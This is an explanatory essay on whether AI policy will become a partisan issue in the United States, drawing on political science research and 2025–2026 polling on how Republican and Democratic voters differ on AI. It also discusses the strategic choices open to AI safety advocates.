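# Will AI become a partisan issue, and can AI safety advocates change that?

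## What it means for AI to become a partisan issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) became part of everyday American politics in the 2020s, and people who follow AI policy disagree about whether Republicans and Democrats will end up on opposite sides of it. Some expect the parties to divide once enough voters care about AI, whatever campaigners do. Others think the allies, messages and bills that campaigners choose affect whether the parties divide, and how badly.

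AI safety advocates are people and organisations pressing for policy to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay in the online AI policy publication Transformer, describes years of closed-door discussion among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly. Part of the field has since turned to mass campaigning, hoping that an organised constituency will move politicians where private briefings did not. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht objected that advocates would be stirring up forces they could not control. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* is concerned more with advocates' conduct than with their reach. It gives the example of a woman who warns the world of an approaching asteroid and, between appearances, posts prolifically about zoning reform.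 Her listeners come to treat the asteroid as a political cause rather than an emergency.

### Attention, contest and division

People use "going partisan" to describe four developments that can happen separately. Salience is how much attention voters and politicians give an issue compared with others. Politicisation is when an issue moves from experts and officials into open political contest, whether or not the parties take opposite sides. Leaders are split by party when most Republican politicians hold one position and most Democratic politicians hold the opposite one, and voters are split by party when the same is true of the people who vote for them. A full partisan split requires both leaders and voters to be divided this way. The usual measure for voters is the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give the same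 answer to a survey question.

Politicians fought over abortion for years before they split by party, and voters split later still. The California State Assembly was one of the first legislatures to take up the issue in modern times, and its members divided along religious lines in the 1960s. *From Personal to Partisan*, a study of the Assembly's votes, found that Catholics in both parties opposed reform. Party was still a weak guide to votes in Congress a decade later. In *Abortion*, Adams (1997) calculated the share of each party's votes that were pro-choice, using 176 House and Senate votes from 1973 to 1994. Until 1979, Senate Republicans divided in about the same proportion as House Democrats, although the issue had been prominent since the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. The parties then diverged, and by 1994 their pro-choice shares were about 65 points apart. In national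 surveys, Republican voters were on average more pro-choice than Democratic voters until the late 1980s, even though the parties in Congress had been moving apart in the opposite direction for most of a decade.

Nuclear power has the reverse pattern, with leaders in agreement and voters apart. Pew Research Center found 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats in favour of expanding it, a partisan gap of 17 points, and Republicans have been the more favourable party every time Pew has asked since 2016. Gallup noted in 2023 that support among the public continued to diverge sharply by party even though leaders on both sides favoured nuclear energy. The following year the Senate passed a bill to speed up new nuclear technology by 88 votes to 2, as the Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse announced in *Carper, Capito, Whitehouse Applaud Senate Passage of Nuclear Energy Bill* (2024). (The vote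 was on a package that also included a fire-safety act, so it overstates the enthusiasm for reactors a little.)

Salience and politicisation are harder to separate, because politicians tend to take up issues that are already getting attention. *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* (Hart, Chinn and Soroka, 2020) counted how often news stories mentioned politicians, a method the same researchers had earlier applied to three decades of climate reporting in *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017* (2020). Covid-19 went from a tenth or less of daily news stories before early March 2020 to more than 40% by mid-March. Mentions of politicians jumped in newspapers within the same fortnight but stayed low and roughly level on network television. The count leaves out activists and doesn't measure how stories frame the issue, but it shows that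 attention rose steeply on network television without politicians taking over the coverage.

Hart and colleagues also point out that politicians politicise a danger even when they unite against it, and that this need not be harmful. Americans in both parties broadly agreed on closing schools and restricting international travel in that period, but 83% of Republicans rated President Trump's handling of the virus good or excellent, compared with 18% of Democrats. The parties can therefore split on one question within an issue and still agree on others. AI involves at least as many separate questions. A large partisan gap over whether a given president is handling AI well would be little evidence of a gap over whether companies should test their models before release.

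### The American setting

Almost every American officeholder belongs to one of two parties, so a voter with no settled view of a new issue can adopt the position of the party they already support. Political scientists call signals of where a party or its leaders stand "party cues." Adams treats members of Congress as arguably the most consistently important source of these cues, since they vote hundreds of times a year and talk to the press between votes. Cues have little effect when a party's politicians disagree among themselves, and more effect as they come to agree. Voters may also come to believe that one party handles an issue better than the other, which political scientists call issue ownership. A party can own an issue even when both parties share the goal. For example, both may want less crime while the public trusts one of them more to reduce it.

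Before a general election, parties choose their candidates in primaries, where most voters are the party's own supporters. Primaries give organised groups a way to change a party without changing anyone's mind. Hardly any members of Congress switched sides on abortion; Adams found that the vast majority voted the same way more than 90% of the time over their careers. The parties moved because new members replaced old ones. Adams cites interviews in which Republican officials and polling firms told the political scientists Brady and Schwartz that anti-abortion groups mobilised in primaries against pro-choice Republicans running for the Senate. He reasons that even a one-percentage-point advantage for candidates with the "right" view would compound across nearly 470 seats every two years. Some AI safety advocates also see primaries as a way to have influence, and *The 2028 presidential primaries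 could be crucial for AI outcomes* urges advocates to put effort into finding and nominating a good candidate.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and the majority party seldom has 60 seats, so a united minority can block nearly any bill except certain budget measures. A president can act without Congress by issuing an executive order, which directs federal agencies, but the next president can cancel it. President Biden issued a broad order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. States can also pass their own AI laws, so preemption, meaning federal action that blocks states from making or enforcing such laws, has become a separate dispute.

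### Why advocates fear a split

Advocates who fear a partisan split often borrow their account of it from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two political scientists who tried to explain why American policy changes little for years and then changes abruptly. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) start from the fact that Congress and the president can attend to only a few things at once. Nearly everything else goes to a policy subsystem, the settled set of officials, interest groups and ideas that handles one policy area, such as insurance or policing. Inside a subsystem, specialists bargain out of the public eye and policy changes in small steps. Occasionally an issue moves into what the theory calls macropolitics, where Congress and the president take it up directly, with the press and the public watching, and large changes become possible.

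An issue often escapes its policy subsystem through a new problem definition, the account of what is wrong that a bill or campaign rests on. Civilian nuclear power's subsystem protected it while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. It began to lose that protection when opponents shifted the debate to danger and environmental damage. AI can also be defined as a problem in different ways. A bill can focus on company secrecy, racial bias in automated decisions or loss of human control, and each brings in different allies and opponents.

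The fear is that AI safety will move from specialists to the parties, which will fight over it, and that opposing safety rules will become part of one party's identity. That party could then block new laws with 41 senators and undo executive orders whenever it won the White House. Gun policy is a common example. Officials and experts treated it largely as crime prevention until a revolt at the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention turned the organisation from hunting and marksmanship towards defending the right to bear arms. States have since gone in opposite directions, some letting people carry guns without a permit and others letting courts remove guns from people judged dangerous.

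The borrowing changes the theory in one important respect, because macropolitics for Baumgartner and Jones depends on who is paying attention and need not involve party conflict. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, and crime policy then returned to its subsystem. Baumgartner and colleagues add that an issue must reach the top of the agenda before a major change can happen, though reaching it doesn't guarantee one. Keeping AI safety quiet may therefore avoid a party fight, but it will also tend to produce only small adjustments, which is a problem for advocates who believe the danger calls for a sweeping law.

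How bad a partisan split would be depends on how much policy a person thinks AI requires. Even on guns, large majorities in both parties support some restrictions, such as keeping firearms from people under domestic-violence restraining orders. A party generally hostile to AI rules would very probably still accept a few, and someone who thinks a few are enough need not worry much about a split. Others in the field doubt that a split would be a disaster. They argue that a proposal that offends nobody is easy to ignore, and that a party that adopts a cause brings it votes, money and officials.

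### What "changing the outcome" could mean

Advocates might affect whether the parties split over AI, when they split, how deeply, and which side each party takes. They might influence some of these and not others. They might be unable to prevent a split but still delay it by three years, which would matter a good deal if Congress passed a law in the meantime. Or they might make the split shallower without changing its timing, so that the parties fought over data centres or chatbots for children while agreeing on tests for the most dangerous models.

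A forecast that AI must split the parties should also account for how rarely issues do so. According to the theory Adams tested, which Edward Carmines and James Stimson developed from the history of racial politics, only a few issues ever reshape the party system. These issues cut across existing party lines, stay salient for an unusually long time and are "easy", meaning that people can form an opinion without expert knowledge. Most issues get resolved or fade. AI might meet all of those conditions, but it has not yet been salient for long.

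Answering each of the four questions requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if advocates had acted differently, and nobody can observe the latter. Suppose the parties divide over AI in 2028, after two years of advertising by safety groups. The advertising may have caused the division, hastened one that was already coming, or had no effect. If advocates seek support from both parties and the parties don't divide, their efforts may have worked, or voters may not yet have cared enough for either party to pick a side.

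Scholars still disagree, half a century later, about how the parties came to take opposite sides on abortion. Adams concluded that politicians led and voters followed, because Democrats in Congress would have become less pro-choice if they had been copying their voters. O'Brian (2019), in *Before Reagan*, looked earlier and found that by 1970 ordinary people who opposed abortion already tended to hold conservative views on civil rights, Vietnam and feminism. In his account, once Republicans had recruited racial conservatives and military hawks, they had a reason to oppose abortion too, and bargains among leaders mattered less than other scholars had supposed. The California study puts more weight on organised movements, with feminists allying with the Democrats and the Christian Right with the Republicans. If O'Brian is right, an abortion campaigner in 1975 had little influence over which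 party would take up the cause, whereas if the California account is nearer the truth, the campaigners' own alliances largely determined it. The disagreement over whether AI safety advocates can influence how the parties divide on AI is the same one, except that the parties have not yet settled into sides.

Polls repeated over time can show when a partisan split began and how deep it is, but they are much weaker evidence of what caused it. Adams had over twenty years of surveys and votes, and found that the partisan gaps among politicians and among voters tended to move together from year to year (a correlation of 0.40 after he removed the long-run trend). That was still too few observations for the standard statistical tests of which gap drove the other, so he relied instead on reasoning about the direction of movement. Pollsters have far fewer years of comparable questions on AI.

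Experiments test cause directly. Researchers show a party cue or campaign message to randomly chosen people, show the rest something else, and compare their answers. The difference is the message's effect, at least for a few minutes and on people who had no choice about reading it. In ordinary life, most of them would never have seen the message, and the other side would have replied to it. Case studies of legislation are closer to real politics because they follow a bill from drafting to final vote and can show which legislators changed their position and what reasons they gave. But a case study of a single bill can't show what would have happened without the advocates. Past technologies and scares have known outcomes, including some where the parties never split, but there are not many of them, and campaigners can usually find one that supports their case.

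## How far apart Republican and Democratic voters are on AI

Pollsters have asked Americans how worried they are about AI, whether the government is doing enough about it and which party they trust to handle it. These questions measure people's current views of AI, not how many expect the parties to divide over it.

The partisan gap depends heavily on what the pollster asks. On questions that don't name a politician or a party, it ranged from zero to about 24 points in 2025 and 2026. "Republicans" and "Democrats" here usually include independents who lean towards that party, because several of the main pollsters count them together.

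### Concern

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same basic question in six surveys since 2021, which is whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Republicans were more worried at first. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and Tech Brew (2025) put the Republican figure about 15 points higher. In 2023, the shares were 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that by June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, they were 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats.

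The national level of concern barely changed, from 52% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, because Republican concern fell by nine points while Democratic concern rose by five. Part of the earlier Democratic increase may come from a change in wording, since the 2021 question opened with a short definition of AI programs that later surveys omitted, but this can't explain any shift after 2022.

Equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's June 2025 survey, which could mean that the parties had converged or that Democrats were overtaking Republicans in concern. Pew repeated the question with 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found 52% more concerned than excited, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the result down by age and not by party. Other pollsters' 2026 figures make the second explanation look more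 likely, because they show more worry among Democrats.

More Democrats than Republicans think AI is moving too quickly, but two 2026 polls found gaps of very different sizes. At the turn of May and June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. AP-NORC (2026), the joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September and found a gap of 22 points, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

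### The margin of error on a gap

A poll's headline margin of error understates the uncertainty in a partisan gap because it applies to the whole sample. AP-NORC's margin is 2.9 percentage points for all 2,140 adults, but 4.7 points for the 669 Republicans and 4.3 points for the 1,066 Democrats. These margins use a 95% confidence level, which means that if the pollsters drew many such samples, about 19 in 20 would land within that distance of the true figure.

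A gap compares two groups, and chance can throw off either of them, so the gap's margin is larger than both. Because the two errors are independent, the way to combine them is to square each margin, add the squares and take the square root:

√(4.7² + 4.3²) = √(22.09 + 18.49) = √40.58 ≈ 6.4

The true gap on "too quickly" therefore probably lies between 16 and 28 points. (Adding the two margins directly would give a margin of 9 points, which is too cautious because both samples would have to miss by their full margin in opposite directions.) A five-point gap in a poll of this size could easily be zero. The change in the gap between two such polls has a margin of √(6.4² + 6.4²), or about 9 points, so a reported six-point widening since the spring may be noise.

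These margins include the design effect, the precision lost when pollsters weight respondents to match the population. A simple random sample of 1,066 people would have a margin of 3.0 points instead of 4.3. The margins don't include error from people who never answer. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4% for the survey. Weighting corrects some of the resulting imbalance, but if Republicans who take surveys think differently about AI from Republicans who don't, a larger sample won't correct that error.

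Chance is unlikely to explain why YouGov found a five-point gap between the parties and AP-NORC found a 22-point gap, unless YouGov interviewed very few partisans. The answer options differed, since YouGov's percentages leave room for people who were unsure and AP-NORC's add up to 99%. But making unsure people choose should raise the share saying "too quickly", and among Republicans that share was 12 points lower in AP-NORC's poll. AP-NORC asked specifically about AI technology in the United States, which might have made people think of foreign competition. Opinion may also have changed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) recounts that leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in the weeks before the AP-NORC poll and President Trump pushed back. Because the pollsters and question wordings differed, nobody can say how much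 of the difference was a Republican response to Trump.

A second September poll found a gap in the same direction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, in a survey for The Economist on 18–21 September. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans covers only strong worry, since the 29% excludes Republicans who think the risks are real but less than "very serious".

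People's worries also differ by subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July survey of 1,320 adults on the effect they expected AI to have over the next ten years.

| Share expecting a negative effect on | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
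| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| The United States overall | 41% | 36% | 5 |

Republicans and Democrats differ most on AI's effect on the environment, an issue that divided them long before chatbots. The gap is narrow on children and privacy, where majorities of both parties expect AI to do harm. In the centre's spring survey, 57% of each party expected AI to be good for medical research.

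### Regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked, in both of its 2026 surveys, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said too little, in a sample of 1,330. In the summer, the shares were 80% and 58%. The gap went from 24 points to 22, which is no detectable change. If anything, both parties moved towards wanting more regulation.

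In the summer, only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans thought the government had gone too far in regulating AI. The parties differ because 31% of Republicans, but only 12% of Democrats, said there was "about the right amount" of regulation. Trump was in office, so Republicans who gave that answer may have been expressing satisfaction with him as much as a view about AI. The gap can be far smaller when people are asked what they want rather than how the government has done. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated, in a survey of 5,154 adults that July. The sample wasn't random, so its size is less reassuring than it looks.

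Voters' confidence in the government to regulate AI depends heavily on which party holds the White House, and voters who lack that confidence may still want strict rules. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults the same question in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence, so a 16-point gap had become a 13-point gap in the other direction. Anderson and Bishop found that in the spring of 2025, 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well and 54% trusted the European Union to do so. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% trusted the European Union.

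Confidence in companies is harder to explain that way, because elections don't change who runs them. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. Republicans may have become less trusting since then. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group, though Republicans remained the most trusting.

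Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, protect American workers and promote innovation. About eight in ten adults gave human control that rating. The parties differed more on preventing environmental harm, which mattered more to Democrats, and competing with other countries, which mattered more to Republicans.

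Voters in both parties became more opposed to having new data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, built nearby. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's March and July surveys, opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Democratic opposition was still about 15 points higher in July, but Republican opposition had nearly matched the Democratic level from March.

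The gap on "too little" regulation is somewhat wider than the 17-point gap on expanding nuclear power, an issue the parties have fought over for decades. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), which covers the spring survey, allows a more direct comparison with other long-contested issues. Respondents said whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better, a gap of 65 points. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

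When a question names Harris and Trump, people tend to answer out of party loyalty whatever the subject, so the 65-point gap mostly measures what they think of the two politicians. AI still had the smallest gap of the eight subjects, and 22% of each party said Harris would have done about the same, compared with only 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. So in the spring of 2026, before Trump's September campaign against calls for a slowdown, a fair number of partisans couldn't see, or hadn't yet been told, how the parties differed on AI.

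### Slowing down and competition with China

Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reported that 63% of respondents to the September 2026 Politico Poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were divided on whether it would be acceptable to slow down to reduce that risk and potentially fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to put keeping the lead first. People can evidently believe in the danger without accepting that tradeoff, and the parties seem to differ on whether to accept it.

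A poll from six months earlier makes that result look less settled. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow a country like China to take the lead. Limited regulation worried more people, by 43% to 33%, and Republicans chose it slightly more often than Democrats (48% to 42%). Nearly a quarter weren't sure. The March question was about the risk of regulating companies while competing with China, whereas the September one was about the risk of slowing the technology down while facing foreign competition, so a Republican could consistently distrust AI companies and oppose letting China take the lead. Between the two polls, Trump also argued that slowing down would give China an advantage, which may have changed some people's minds.

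### Which party voters trust with AI

In March 2026, 57% of registered voters told NBC News that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and voters thought neither party was handling AI policy well (Smith, 2026, *Poll*). Later polls that asked people to pick a party seem to contradict one another. Fox News (2026) had Democrats slightly ahead in April. Republicans led by two points in a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll, and *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described AI as the only issue in the poll on which they led. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage" among 1,074 likely voters surveyed within days of the Siena poll. At the start of October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) put Democrats nine points ahead.

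Most of the disagreement comes from how easily respondents could decline to choose a party. The last column of the table below shows the Democratic share among respondents who picked one of the two parties.

| Poll in 2026 | Reported by | Democrats | Republicans | Chose neither side | Democratic share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | Fox News | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
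| New York Times/Siena, September | Rothschild | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| AP-NORC, September | Labow | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% |
| Navigator, October | Navigator Research | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

On that measure, three of the four polls are within four points of each other, close to an even split. Navigator is the exception, and its question offered "Trump and Republicans" as one choice where others offered the Republican Party. Only a third of its respondents approved of Trump's handling of AI, so including his name probably reduced support for the Republican option. Results also depend on whether a poll samples adults, registered voters or likely voters, since likely voters will favour whichever party's supporters are keener to vote that year.

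Partisans are also more likely to pick their own party when a poll pushes them to choose. In the Fox News poll, where almost nobody abstained, 84% of Republicans said their party would handle AI better. AP-NORC allowed people to answer "neither" or "both equally", and only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party, while roughly three in ten said neither, according to Ortutay and Sanders. The AP-NORC result is the better guide to issue ownership, because a Republican who has to choose between the two parties may pick Republicans without thinking they would handle AI better.

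By that standard, neither party owned AI in the autumn of 2026. Navigator Research found that 44% of respondents trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. In the Times/Siena poll, Democrats led by seven points on the economy, seven on immigration and ten on the deficit, so voters who had turned against Republicans on nearly everything else had not done so on AI.

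### Using AI at work

Democrats use AI at work a little more than Republicans do. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses survey responses from 17,369 people in Gallup's panel of American workers, collected over 2024 and 2025. In the second quarter of 2024, 13.2% of Democrats and 9.6% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly. By the end of 2025, those shares had risen to 27.8% and 22.5%.

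Party itself seems to have little to do with the gap. In the sample, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans, and graduates tend to have jobs where AI is useful. When Bloom and Makridis compared workers with similar education in similar industries and occupations, the partisan gap disappeared, and in some versions of the calculation it reversed. They assigned independents to the party each had last named and dropped those who had never named one, so the finding only covers people with some history of partisanship.

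Differences in AI use don't explain why Democrats are more concerned about AI than Republicans. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Democrats use AI more at work, so if use drove opinion, they would be the less worried party. When the same survey asked about use of any kind, not just at work, Democrats and Republicans reported nearly identical rates.

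### Wording and sponsors

Two questions about losing work to AI show how far wording can move a partisan gap. Gallup asked workers how likely it was that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years, and 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it at least somewhat likely, as Bloom and Makridis report. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how worried people were that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours. Among those with jobs, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans were at least somewhat worried. The surveys were a few months apart, and cut hours are a milder threat than a lost job. Still, a gap of one point became a gap of 18. Asking for a prediction makes people think about their own workplace, while asking about worry seems to draw in their general feeling about AI. (The Axios Harris Poll got a gap of eight points by asking about harm to careers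 and wages, as The Washington Times (2026) noted.)

Sponsors affect results mainly by deciding what to ask and which answers to publicise. Many of the polls that advocates cite come from groups with a position on AI. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. The report covers benefits, risks and timelines before who should govern the technology. If the survey asked its questions in that order, respondents had spent several minutes thinking about danger before they gave a view on policy. The margin of error of 2.2 points doesn't cover any effect of question order. A sponsor's politics also don't reliably predict the results. Navigator, a progressive project, found a Democratic lead on AI, but so did Rasmussen Reports, whose polls have often leaned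 Republican.

Tracking one pollster's question over time removes most of these problems, but the results are still unsteady. In Navigator Research's surveys, the share of Republicans with a favourable view of AI minus the share with an unfavourable view was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in October. The October interviews followed a White House summit at which Trump appeared with technology executives, so Republicans may have been taking a cue from him, though one-month swings in a subgroup are partly noise. Individuals' answers also shifted between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys, which 1,241 people answered both times. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everybody had kept the same position relative to everybody else. For answers about data centres, it was 0.55. These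 correlations suggest that many Americans gave a noticeably different answer about AI after only four months.

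## The argument that public attention will divide the parties whatever advocates do

Although neither party owned AI as an issue in the autumn of 2026, some people think a partisan split is coming whatever AI safety advocates do. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI's effects on people's lives will make it a salient issue.
2. In a two-party system with primaries, politicians gain by taking opposite sides on salient issues.
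3. Voters adopt the position of the party they already support.
4. The parties will therefore split over AI, and it matters little which allies, messages and bills advocates choose.

Some who argue this way expect AI safety to be partisan by 2028 if AI keeps improving at roughly its current rate. They think the cause is promising for now because it has bills with sponsors in both parties. They attribute the split they expect to the American political system, which has primaries and no tradition of coalition government, and to voters who care more about social issues than economic ones. They are partly responding to the charge that AI governance groups alienated the right by working so closely with Democrats, and they think better behaviour would have changed little. They advise advocates to delay public attention for as long as possible and to pass useful bills quietly in the meantime.

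### Volatility and the case for delay

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht also expects AI to become salient, but predicts volatile policy more than a clean split between the parties. Few people can see how AI is affecting an economy, so they rely on simple stories. If unemployment rises for any reason, voters who have heard that AI destroys jobs will blame AI. They are unlikely to credit it with faster growth, which is too diffuse to trace to AI. Some of the gravest risks, such as the misuse of AI in biology, may give no clear warning before they cause serious harm. Support for an AI bill would then rise and fall with the economy and the public mood, regardless of the bill's merits.

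Politicians will fit AI into their existing causes. Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing opponent of corporate power, has called for a pause in AI development, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of big technology companies, has turned against the AI labs. Leicht doubts that AI policy specialists can control how well such links last or how aggrieved voters feel. Specialists can still speed up or delay public attention, and they can "anchor" a debate by preparing ideas that politicians will later use.

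Leicht recommends one of two strategies depending on the policy. "Riding the dragon" suits subjects that will attract public attention anyway, or policies that can't pass without it, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose work. In these cases, advocates should work out what politicians will want to say and supply a good version of it early. A politician planning to campaign on lost jobs might be persuaded to propose higher corporate taxes in general, which Leicht prefers to a narrow tax on AI usage. Public attention is most useful for blocking proposals. Opponents of a moratorium on state AI laws ranged from artists in Nashville to people on the right-wing programme *War Room* who feared an AI catastrophe. They could defeat it without agreeing on anything else, and they have since struggled to agree on what to ask for.

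"Borrowing some time" is for policies that need precision, where a slightly wrong law could do more harm than good. Leicht puts safety rules for the most capable models in this group, and probably international treaties too. Groups on both sides would use their political spending to keep candidates talking about other subjects. Leicht thinks this is fairly easy, because politicians have little stake in a topic they haven't yet raised. When a policy needs precision but will draw attention anyway, the prospect of public anger can push companies to compromise early.

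One objection to delay is that it keeps the public out of a decision that affects everyone. Leicht replies that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their terms, after which voters can judge the record. That is a reasonable defence of legislators who work quietly, but a weaker one of companies and campaign groups that coordinate their money so that candidates avoid a subject, because voters can only judge a record they have been told about. The plan also needs nearly everyone to keep to it, since one ambitious candidate can draw public attention to the subject.

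### Whether AI will hold voters' attention

The public was largely paying attention to AI by the midterm elections of November 2026. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure probably overstates AI's importance to voters. People readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, and this question combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike for reasons unrelated to AI. The question also didn't rank AI against inflation or health care, as a measure of salience should.

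The first step of the argument looks sound for AI in general. It is weaker for AI safety, because voters who say AI matters may be thinking about electricity bills, jobs or the chatbots their children use.

### What a president's position does

The best support for the second step, that politicians gain by taking opposite sides, comes from research on presidents. In *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), the political scientist Frances Lee studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. She reasoned that senators from the president's party share the credit when a presidential proposal succeeds, while senators from the other party gain little and may lose by it. Both groups therefore have a reason to vote with their own party, whatever the proposal contains. Lee found that the parties were systematically farther apart on items from the president's agenda, even after she controlled for the subject of each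 vote to account for the possibility that presidents pick divisive subjects.

Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010) cites Lee's research on Senate issues where the two sides had no clear ideological positions. Of these, 39% ended in party-line votes, rising to 56% when the president took a position. AI safety is arguably this kind of issue, since neither party has a long-held position on testing AI models. The increase is large, but 44% of the issues on which the president took a position still didn't end in a party-line vote.

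The effect may have grown since the end of the period Lee's data cover. In *Presidential Partisanship and Legislative Cooperation in the U.S. Senate, 1993-2021*, Alexander and Jacobs (2023) argue that presidents have become more central as figureheads of their parties, and that this changes the incentives of senators in both parties.

But Lee measured the effect of presidents, while the inevitability argument is about public attention. One can occur without the other, since a president can take a position on an obscure bill and the public can care about something the president ignores. On AI, the two came at nearly the same time. President Trump spoke against slowing AI down in September 2026, and *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Associated Press, 2026) described possible contenders for the 2028 nomination taking up the danger that Trump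 was playing down. By the end of October, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry.

Other politicians were more timid. In *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry*, Wilkins (2026) argued in mid-September that neither party was willing to exploit mistrust of AI companies before the midterms, although large majorities of both parties' voters wanted them to. The two accounts, published a day apart, can both be right, because somebody preparing for a Democratic presidential primary needs Democratic voters, most of whom want more regulation, while a candidate for Congress seven weeks from a general election also has to consider how a rich industry might spend its money.

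A party gains by opposing the other on an issue only if enough voters share its position. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states that November, and voters went against the industry in 40 of them. A party that took the industry's side in those places would have gained very little. When voters broadly agree, politicians can still fight over things like who is to blame or whose bill is better, but they are less likely to fight over whether to regulate at all.

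### Bills that pass while nobody is watching

The advice to delay attention relies heavily on the "Secret Congress" thesis, which Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias named and published in the newsletter Slow Boring in 2021. It holds that Congress passes bipartisan bills because the public isn't paying attention. When a bill is famous, the minority party expects its passage to help the president, and a member who votes for it risks a primary challenge for handing the other side a win. An obscure bill doesn't count as a win for anyone, so members can bargain over its contents.

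Bazelon and Yglesias's examples include a rewrite of federal school policy under President Obama and a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics. Under Trump, Congress put $35 billion into clean-energy research in a bill that its supporters didn't present as climate legislation. They advise campaigners to brief congressional staff, help interested members with the drafting, and keep the president out of it. They suggest that campaigners often do the opposite because press coverage is easier to show to funders.

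Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* objects that agreement may cause the lack of coverage, rather than the other way around, because journalists have little reason to cover a bill that everyone supports. If so, keeping a contested bill out of the news wouldn't make anyone agree to it. Some evidence for this objection comes from the Niskanen Center's *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking*, in which the political scientist Mary Layton Atkinson found that important laws got five times more coverage when they passed by slim majorities. Reporters evidently prefer to cover conflict, so a list of bipartisan laws that got little coverage can't show that the lack of coverage made them possible.

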